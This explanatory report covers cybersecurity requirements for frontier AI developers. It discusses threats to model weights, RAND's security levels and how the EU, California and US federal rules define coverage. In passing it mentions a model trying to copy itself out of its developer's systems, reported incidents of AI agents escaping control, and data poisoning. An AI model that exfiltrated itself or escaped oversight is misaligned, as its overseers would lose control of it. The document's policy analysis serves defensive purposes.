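# Cybersecurity requirements for frontier AI developers and their harmonisation across jurisdictions

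## What a frontier AI developer has to secure, and who sets the rules

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Cybersecurity requirements set out how they must protect those models, and the systems that hold them, against theft, tampering and misuse by insiders. The European Union has a binding law and an accompanying voluntary code, California has its own statute, and the US federal government has relied on executive orders and pledges. Cybersecurity agencies in countries including the United Kingdom and Singapore have published joint advice. Most of the few companies that train frontier models fall under several of these texts, so it matters both how much protection each text requires and whether one set of measures can satisfy them all.

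### What an attacker could take

A developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from a US policy research organisation, explains that the weights condense all the data, improvements in method and computing that went into the model. Outside estimates put the cost of the computing at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights doesn't need to reproduce the model from scratch. They need only computers to run it on and knowledge of its architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which they may be able to infer from the weights. Running the model costs little by comparison, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word).

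A thief with the weights also escapes the developer's control. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they can monitor what customers do. Convergence Analysis, a research group, pointed out in its 2024 review of AI regulation that anyone with a copy can strip out the refusal training. They can then use the model unobserved, and nobody can recall a file that has spread. RAND, citing press reports on models from Meta and Mistral, counted one known leak, "and arguably two", among the most capable models of their time. Once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, guarding its own copy achieves nothing.

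Training code and algorithmic know-how are worth stealing because they can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, whereas stolen weights give the thief a single model that already works. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines the know-how as the techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems, from ways of cleaning training data to ways of making a finished model answer faster. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had obtained the technique before its publication could have made each of its own language models far more usable.

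Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that language models needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year. A stolen method may therefore be worth a great deal to a rival laboratory that has the computers, data and engineers to apply it. A criminal gang without them could do little with the method except sell it.

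Know-how is also harder to guard than weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a security team can watch for unusual transfers of that size, and most staff can use the model without reading the whole file. An idea may fit into a few sentences and can be found in documents, chat channels and people's heads. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human spying and careless talk as highly feasible routes for attackers of every level, including the weakest. Some said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which today's language models are built on, could leak through an overheard phone call.

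Training data is valuable to competitors, who could add a stolen collection to their own. Developers have less exclusive control over this data because much of it comes from public websites or commercial suppliers. An attacker may prefer to tamper with the data rather than steal it. Adding doctored examples to the training set, a technique called data poisoning, can change how the model behaves. User data consists of what customers type and what the model answers, so a leak exposes private and business affairs, leads to fines and damages trust in the developer. Convergence Analysis saw no clear reason for separate AI rules on user data, since privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already cover it.

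An intruder who controls the computers that train and run a model can copy its weights, alter them, use the model on those computers or shut it down. Isolating the computers from the internet helps protect them, but RAND notes that paying customers expect the model to be online at all times, which limits how far a developer can do this.

### Three tasks that share a name

"AI cybersecurity" can mean securing the developer, securing the products that others build on a model, or limiting the help a model gives hackers. Suppose a bank builds a customer-service assistant on a model from OpenAI. Developer security keeps a spy from copying the model from OpenAI's servers. Product security keeps a customer from tricking the assistant into revealing someone else's account. Limits on misuse keep the model from helping a criminal write software that attacks a hospital. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks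 to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction between methods of attacking AI models and methods of using them to attack others.

Protecting a model's weights from theft takes measures such as guarded server rooms, while protecting the customers of a bank that uses it takes others, such as filters on the model's answers. Legal texts often cover more than one of these tasks. The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in sensitive decisions about people, to resist manipulated inputs and data poisoning, which is product security. It separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models themselves, and only this second duty concerns frontier developer security.

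The tasks still depend on one another. Anyone who steals a model can remove its refusals, so the limits on misuse hold only if the developer keeps the model secure. The more a model could help an attacker, the stronger the case for securing it. Google tightened its security after judging that a version of its Gemini model was close to being able to assist damaging cyberattacks, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025).

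### Whether developers need to be told

The economic argument for regulation is that a developer bears only part of the harm when its model is stolen. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business, the safeguard saves it an average of $20 million a year, so a sensible firm does not buy it. If the thief's use of the model would also do $4 billion of harm to the public, the safeguard is worth $100 million a year to society as a whole. Unless the law makes the firm pay for losses that fall on other people, it will leave them out of its calculation and spend too little on security.

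Competition pushes in the same direction. Mitch and colleagues argue that companies racing to build better models may see security as something that slows them down, especially if they suspect that their rivals are skimping on it. They cite former employees who described a lax attitude. Security probably falls furthest short against foreign intelligence services, which ordinary companies do not normally plan to withstand. The laboratories' published policies also differ on what triggers stronger protection and which controls are then applied. The US federal government has not left security to the market in other industries, such as nuclear power, electricity and health care.

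Convergence Analysis, by contrast, argued in 2024 that mandatory rules would be unlikely to change much, because leading laboratories already have money, expertise and large security teams, and the weights are their competitive advantage. It added that governments enforce such rules badly, since authorities had applied the GDPR only sporadically and few agencies could evaluate a frontier laboratory's defences.

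Developers clearly have a commercial motive to protect weights, but the economic argument is about whether that motive is strong enough. Convergence Analysis itself thought it highly likely that a prominent laboratory would soon suffer a breach involving a frontier model. Its doubts about enforcement are more persuasive, because a vague duty that nobody can check may cost money and protect nothing. Mitch and colleagues concede that frontier AI, unlike nuclear power, has little precedent for a security lapse at a private company doing grave harm to society, so the $4 billion in the example could be far higher or close to nothing. Strict rules may also shut out smaller firms, slow larger ones and give competitors in China an advantage. Limiting the rules to the few largest developers eases the first of these problems, but not the other two.

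### Kinds of instrument and their force

The EU's AI Act legally requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity. That wording leaves "adequate" undefined, but the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 gives more detail. The code is voluntary. Providers that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance by other means.

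Technical standards are even more detailed. Special Publication 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists about a thousand security controls in 20 families. A private company does not have to follow such a catalogue unless a law, regulator or contract makes it compulsory, although some frontier developers cite it in their own policies. Guidance has even less force. For example, the US National Security Agency's AI centre published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024, a set of best practices with no penalty for ignoring them.

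Governments can also set cybersecurity requirements through their purchasing contracts. A clause in US defence contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires suppliers to protect sensitive defence information with specified cybersecurity measures. Such conditions are contractually binding, but they do not apply to companies that choose not to sell to the government.

An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gave agencies deadlines of 30 and 60 days to strengthen cybersecurity, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the order created only a voluntary framework for frontier models. An order can impose duties on companies only where an existing statute gives the president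 that power. President Biden's order of October 2023 used such a power to make developers of the largest models report how they protected their weights. A later president can revoke an order, as President Trump did with Biden's in January 2025.

### From advice to obligation

The rules began as voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. That September, some companies began to publish policies on how they would test for severe risks and secure their models. On 27 November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the Guidelines for Secure AI System Development, which cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Agencies from 18 countries, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Germany and Nigeria, endorsed them (NCSC, *UK and US develop new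 global guidelines for AI security*). CISA (2023) presented the guidelines as recommendations, and the NCSC aimed them primarily at providers whose systems use models that an organisation hosts, so they were closer to advice on product security than to a rule for the laboratories.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, but neither government could penalise a company that failed to do so. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later counted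 four more signatories and twelve companies with published policies.

Legislators then wrote much of this content into binding law. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. California's frontier AI statute, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, the security of unreleased model weights. Some of these developers are based in California and had already made such commitments in Seoul.

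Congress had passed no federal AI law by October 2026, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported, although incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control had made security a higher priority. On 29 September the White House and six technology companies signed a one-page accord instead. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists its contents as safety policies, risk reviews, audits and outside evaluations, all of them voluntary. The accord may still acquire some legal weight, because voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that never signed, as Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) notes.

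### Harmonisation, reciprocity and preemption

Suppose a food truck sells lunch in two towns, each with its own inspector and its own rule on how cold the truck's refrigerator must be. Harmonisation aligns the two rules so that one refrigerator setting satisfies both. Under reciprocity, the second town accepts the first town's certificate instead of inspecting the truck again. Preemption occurs when the state passes a refrigerator law that displaces the towns' rules. Floor preemption still lets a town require a colder refrigerator, while ceiling preemption does not. The owner still faces two inspections if the towns harmonise their rules without reciprocity, and reciprocity alone helps only as far as the two rules coincide.

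American officials use the first two terms in much this way. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *Request for Information on Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* (2023) described harmonisation as a common set of baseline requirements across industries, with each regulator able to require more. It defined reciprocity as one agency accepting another's finding on whether a company complies. Between countries, the realistic aim is often a looser harmonisation, in which the texts may differ as long as a company can meet them all with the same measures.

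Referring to a shared standard does not guarantee consistent requirements. A presidential advisory committee whose work the office cited observed that most US cybersecurity regulations rest on consensus standards, but that regulators apply them so differently that the requirements diverge. Companies active in several states already face differing state rules in other fields, including New York's cybersecurity rules for financial firms and California's for internet-connected devices.

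The current dispute in Congress is over preemption, or whether federal law should override state AI laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). After the November elections, co-sponsor Lori Trahan was reworking the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that her version would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one, an approach called floor preemption.

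## Which developers and models the rules cover

Most frontier AI rules identify the developers they cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶, ten times higher, in SB 53, California's frontier AI statute. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, though it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Some rules also consider the company's size, and a few let officials designate a model or judge it by its measured abilities.

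### The tests in each law

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model is an exception. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes this exception as a waiver from the European AI Office, which supervises such models. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or reach match those of the most advanced models. The classification does not depend on the provider's revenue.

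California divides developers into two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue, counting its affiliates, in the previous calendar year, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. California's cybersecurity duty, which is to publish a framework describing how the developer secures its model weights, applies only to large frontier developers.

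Legislators raised the figure from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Other states then took up the same pair of numbers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "substantially harmonized". A Utah bill that died in the state Senate also used both numbers, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported.

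At the federal level, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but measures developer size differently. A developer would count as large if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A third tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. These figures come from the bill as introduced in July, and co-sponsor Lori Trahan has since revised it.

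South Korea's AI Basic Act attaches its safety duties to systems whose training compute reaches a level set by decree, also 10²⁶.

| Rule | Training compute | Test of company size | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | None | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Stricter tier above $500 million a year in revenue | January 2026 |
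| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Stricter tier above $500 million a year in revenue | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10²⁶ | Stricter tier above $500 million a year in revenue | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months: $50 million revenue and $1 billion AI spending; top tier $5 billion and $10 billion | Not yet law |
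| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ or more | None for the safety duties | January 2026 |

The American state laws put these duties on developers alone. A cloud company that stores a developer's weights therefore has no direct duty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and the developer has to secure the company's cooperation by contract. California's failed SB 1047 would also have bound the companies that supply computing power, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

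### A worked example

Developers estimate training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the individual weights) and by the number of tokens in the training data. The six reflects how training works. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. A model of 400 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens therefore uses

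6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is almost ten times the EU threshold and 4 per cent below the American one. But developers usually go on to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, or apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and the developer adjusts it according to how well they score. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53 counts the computing power used for this later work towards the total. The FRONTIER Act bill does the same.

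If the developer trains the model on 2 trillion tokens of its own answers, the same formula adds 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations and brings the total to 1.008 × 10²⁶, just over the American threshold. Near the threshold, whether a model crosses it can depend on which steps the developer counts. Generating the answers also takes about two operations per parameter for each token. With 1.5 trillion tokens instead, the total is 9.96 × 10²⁵ if the developer counts only the training step, but 1.008 × 10²⁶ if it also counts generating the answers. SB 53 includes computing for reinforcement learning but doesn't list which steps that covers.

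Once the model crosses the threshold, the developer's obligations depend on its revenue. If it had revenue of $400 million last year, it would have to publish a report on each new model in California, report critical safety incidents and respect whistleblower protections. With $600 million, it would also have to publish and follow a framework that includes its security practices. Kodama and Chen note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

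The FRONTIER Act could reverse the two companies' classifications. If the $400 million company had spent $1 billion on AI over three years, it would count as large under the bill and need a framework and a yearly independent audit, though it would stay in California's lower tier. If the $600 million company had spent only $800 million, it would be large in California but not under the federal bill.

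### Laboratories without revenue

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that an earlier federal draft, published in June 2026, required even an ordinary frontier developer to have revenue above $50 million, whereas the state laws use revenue only to define the large tier. The draft would therefore have excluded a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars from investors and trained a frontier model but had not yet sold anything.

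The July bill closes this loophole for incident reports and transparency reports, because its lowest tier has no revenue test. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace*, credits the bill with closing the loophole for this reason, but the bill leaves it open for weight security. Only large developers must publish the framework that covers weight security, and a large developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that spent $3 billion and sold nothing would still have no duty under the bill to secure its weights.

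According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's proposed framework would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. Letting either figure suffice is better for cybersecurity, because stolen model weights are just as dangerous if their owner has no customers, and a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford to protect them.

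### When the duties begin

Weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, and a thief gains most from a model that nobody else has yet, so security duties need to apply before release. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill both cover developers that have started to train a frontier model, though they don't require transparency reports until the developer deploys it.

The size tests also cause delays. A company whose revenue passes $500 million in March becomes a large developer in California only the following January, because the state uses revenue from the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act would apply its size tests every month but give a newly large developer 90 days to publish its framework. No framework would be due until a year after the bill became law.

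Developers may also use a model internally long before customers see it. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such internal use, normally every three months. The FRONTIER Act would make them explain how they decide whether to use a model internally. A rival proposal, the draft SAFE AI Act, would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would have government evaluators test models before internal as well as external deployment, although most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

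The EU's rules are less clear about models that have not been released. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Yet a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, and companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to securing a model throughout its life. A model intended for European customers therefore needs protection before its launch, but one that a laboratory keeps purely for its own research may fall outside the Act, even if it is the laboratory's most capable model.

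### Open-weight models

SB 53 requires developers to secure "unreleased model weights", and the FRONTIER Act bill would require the same for "nonpublic" ones. The duty to secure a model's weights therefore ends when the developer makes the model open-weight by publishing them for anyone to download. The duty continues if the developer only sells access through a website, because the weights remain private. An unpublished variant of an open-weight model, such as a test version that does not refuse requests, also remains covered if the original was.

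The EU's Code of Practice likewise ends the security commitment once a developer has published the model's weights or securely deleted them. It also exempts any model that is less capable than one already available for download. California's SB 53 has no such exemption. If a downloadable model overtook one whose weights a company had kept private, the company could relax that model's security under the Code but would still have to follow its published framework under SB 53.

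Publishing a model's weights can trigger other duties. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, it is one of the changes that may require a new risk assessment, and the developer would then have to produce a new transparency report. Assessing the risks before release makes sense because the developer has little control over the model afterwards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that the Code, for the same reason, encourages developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release and on warning the businesses that build on their models.

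Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when an advanced model is safe to publish, so one company may publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. This limits what securing model weights can achieve, because security keeps a model's abilities out of the wrong hands only until somebody publishes an equally capable one. The researchers cite a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. That delay could give defenders time to prepare, but it would not justify assuming that security will contain a model's abilities permanently.

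### How well the thresholds work

Training compute doesn't measure improvements made after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, observe that developers now combine several models with other software, known as scaffolding, and that a system's abilities also depend on how much computing it uses when it runs. Neither counts toward training compute. A model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations could outperform one trained with just over that number if it had good scaffolding and enough time to work.

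Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, also produces strong models with little compute. The New York State Senate's original version of the RAISE Act expressly covered models distilled from a frontier model.

If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given ability about every eight months, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in about 27 months. Meanwhile, as budgets grow, more models exceed 10²⁶ operations. JD Supra cites a projection of around 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. A fixed threshold may therefore cover many models that have become ordinary and miss dangerous ones that needed less compute.

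American officials would have limited power to correct this. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year but can only recommend changes, after legislators removed a power for the Attorney General to adjust them. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials raise its thresholds to exempt ordinary models, but never lower them to cover a cheap and dangerous one. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The EU is better placed, since the Commission can amend its threshold and designate individual models.

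Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI companies instead of particular models. This suits cybersecurity because guards, staff checks and network defences protect a whole company. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a model weight covers only frontier models, so a developer could leave a highly capable model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations outside its security framework, even if it sat on the same servers as a covered one. However, a test based only on company size could miss a small firm that had found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

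Measured capability, such as whether a model can help someone break into a power grid, is closer to what regulators care about than compute is, but it is harder to harmonise. Two jurisdictions can align their compute thresholds by agreeing on a number and a way of counting. Capability results depend on the questions, the scaffolding, the running time and the testers' skill, so two agencies could test the same model and disagree. A developer also cannot know the result before training, when it has to decide how much security to build. Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified benchmark, which foreign regulators cannot adopt if they are not allowed to see it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that the administration also declined to publish its framework for "covered frontier models".

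Until that happens, a developer can be above one threshold and below another. Before its reinforcement learning, the model of 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the AI Act if the company offers it in Europe, but under none of the American laws. Because the company must protect every copy that a thief could take, the European duty would improve its security in California too. If it stayed out of the European market, it would have no such duty. It would also have a reason to end training early, because the last 4 per cent could bring a company with more than $500 million in revenue under California's full set of rules. Raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ would remove the mismatch but leave this developer with no security duty under any of the rules in the table, unless the Commission designated its model.

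## How rules decide how much security is enough

A law that covers a developer also has to specify how strong the developer's defences must be. A common approach is to describe the attacker that the defences should stop, since measures that defeat a lone hacker may do little against a foreign intelligence service. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, sorts attackers into five groups and defines a security level for each.

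### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including exploiting faulty software, stealing passwords, tampering with suppliers' products, breaking into buildings and bribing staff. A method made the list if the researchers found evidence of its use, if several experts vouched for secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge. Some methods are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

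The experts then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each group of attackers was to succeed with each method. They assumed a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. The scores are rough averages of their estimates, and the experts agreed far more about weak attackers than about strong ones.

RAND used these scores to help decide which security level each safeguard belongs to. For example, if criminals score 1 for reading data from the faint signals that computer equipment gives off, and intelligence agencies score 3, a safeguard against this method would first appear at the level meant to stop intelligence agencies. RAND found eight methods that are probably infeasible for the three weaker groups but feasible for the stronger ones, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them.

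| Level | Attackers it should stop | A typical safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Logins that need more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
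| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The levels first cover insiders at SL3, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because states may have ways through some layers that the public won't learn about for years.

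Even a good defence can fail if it is attacked often enough. If each attempt independently had a 5 per cent chance of success, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded. RAND's experts scored single operations, but RAND estimates that the leading states can each mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop.

Each level pairs an attacker to stop with a list of measures that experts consider the minimum for doing so. A company can complete the list and still fail to stop the attacker, for instance by leaving a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. RAND therefore describes its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. On SL4 and SL5, their views ranged from thinking that SL3's measures would stop anyone to thinking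 that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Legislators would therefore have much less expert agreement to rely on for a law requiring SL4 than for one requiring SL2.

The 2024 security levels cover only the theft of model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND have since added five parallel levels for algorithmic know-how, based on 44 attack methods.

### Work towards SL5

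RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026. The draft builds on the control catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and focuses on work that takes years, such as constructing secure buildings and getting chip makers to add protective features. Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though according to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

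The task force assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. The main target would be a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, because a model stolen at that stage could speed up a rival's entire programme. The draft therefore covers research and software as well as model weights, and sabotage as well as theft. Its central design is a network with no outside connection that holds the weights in separate enclaves, each confined to one site.

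RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, concluding that developers could build SL5 facilities today with proven technologies. But these facilities would only run finished models, for uses such as national security and emergency response. The task force's network must also support training and research, in which staff constantly change code and move data, so the finding does not show that a whole laboratory could reach SL5 now.

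Official standards are at an early stage. The think tank IAPS consulted 21 experts for *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which found no security standard specifically for AI data centres and recommended developing one in phases. NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 draft and on a "RAND SL3 Standard" for a workshop in July 2026. It has since released a draft analysis of threats and security gaps in AI data centres, with basic recommendations, according to the law-firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). For now, a law that required SL3 or SL5 would refer to a research report or an early draft.

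### Three ways of setting the level

General cybersecurity frameworks have moved from fixed security levels to letting each organisation define its own needs. RAND considers this reasonable when an organisation mainly risks its own money. It is a problem when a breach could harm the public, because companies can reach very different conclusions about how much security is enough. The EU, the US states and the developers' own policies differ in how much of this decision they leave to companies.

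**The EU's security goal.** Under Measure 6.1 of the Code of Practice, the developer writes a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its safeguards are meant to stop. As Kodama and Chen explain, these must at least include outside attackers who do not work for a state, and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems. The developer must also add any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do now and are likely to be able to do later. Measure 6.2 then requires safeguards that meet the goal.

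This minimum covers much the same attackers as SL3, but the measure does not set a RAND level. "Non-state external threats" could mean a hobbyist or the richest criminal gang in the world, and defending against the second costs far more. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) narrows the developer's choice by listing safeguards in an appendix. A developer that departs from the list must justify its alternatives in its Model Report, which it gives to the European AI Office. It must also explain how far its safeguards align with international standards or other guidance, and the Code cites RAND's report as an example. The levels therefore help the AI Office judge a developer's explanation, but developers are not legally required to reach a particular level.

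Making SL3 the legal minimum would require every developer to plan for the same attackers, so none could choose a conveniently weak one. But RAND did not write its lists of measures as legal requirements and expected them to need correction, so a law that made the 2024 list compulsory could force companies to keep buying outdated measures. A law could instead require companies to meet the goal of SL3 without specifying how, although regulators would then need another way to tell whether a company had met it.

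California's SB 53 lets a large developer choose its own security practices, which it must publish and follow. The practices must address threats from people inside and outside the company, but the law doesn't specify how capable those people are assumed to be. According to Kodama and Chen, New York's RAISE Act requires more detailed frameworks but is otherwise similar.

A developer that promises SL4 and achieves only SL3 may have broken California's law, while one that promises SL2 and achieves it has complied. The threat of fines gives company lawyers a reason to keep the promises modest. Publishing the frameworks gives companies a reason to promise more, because customers, investors and journalists can compare them and criticise weak ones, but only if the text is specific. What counts as a violation also remains legally unclear (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers'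 Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

**The companies' capability thresholds.** Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework link safeguards to what a model can do. They name dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and set out the protection that a model with each ability should have. This spares developers the expense of heavy security for harmless models and increases protection as models become more dangerous.

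But the company chooses the threshold, usually runs the tests and can rewrite the policy. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards. Some policy revisions had weakened earlier commitments without clear justification.

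### One model under all three

Suppose a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and sells it in California and the EU. In its published policy, the developer promises roughly SL2 for ordinary models. For any model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, it promises protection against criminal syndicates and insiders, which is roughly SL3. The developer then trains the model further, and new tests show that it could now give a novice that much help.

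Under the company's policy, the result triggers a move to SL3, which requires it to restrict staff access to the weights, start a programme to detect insider threats and add a second independent layer of security. Stelling and colleagues argue that a good policy would also commit the company to pause development or deployment until these controls are ready. If this policy leaves that decision to management, the company could continue both while it builds the controls.

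California's law makes the developer's promise enforceable, so the state could seek a fine if the developer kept the model at SL2. The law itself does not require any security measure in response to the test result. The state would have had little to enforce if the policy had promised only to "consider" stronger security, and the developer could lawfully have kept the model at SL2 if the policy had promised that level for every model regardless of ability.

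Under the EU's Code, the developer should have acted sooner. Its security goal had to include protection against insiders from the start. RAND's SL2 does not cover them, so the developer needed at least some of SL3's protections before the model crossed the threshold. The new ability may also make a foreign state an expected attacker, in which case the goal must cover that state and the safeguards must improve to match. Because the developer deliberately changed the model, it must reassess the risks and update its Model Report before it puts the new version on the European market.

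A developer could satisfy all three with one security programme if it built the programme to SL3, covered the Code's listed safeguards and documented them for both audiences. If a nation-state became an expected attacker, the EU goal would require more than the developer had promised in California, although the developer would probably apply the stronger protection to every copy of the weights.

### The levels developers reach

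Outsiders have published several estimates of developers' security. Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024) that no company met SL3. Thiergart, co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, estimated in the talk *Security* (May 2025) that most laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, though the laboratories had stated nothing publicly. By 2026, the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3.

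Read in order, these estimates suggest progress, but this may partly reflect different ways of judging. They come from different people, none of whom reports a test of a laboratory's defences. Thiergart works closely with laboratory security staff and may know more than she can publish, but she also leads a campaign for stronger security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write more cautiously that most developers "might already be implementing" measures like those at the lower levels.

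Known breaches provide firmer evidence, but each shows only an individual failure. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported incident in April 2026, when an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. Using a model is less serious than copying its weights, but SL3 is supposed to protect against misuse of legitimate access, including suppliers' access, so the incident casts some doubt on the higher estimates.

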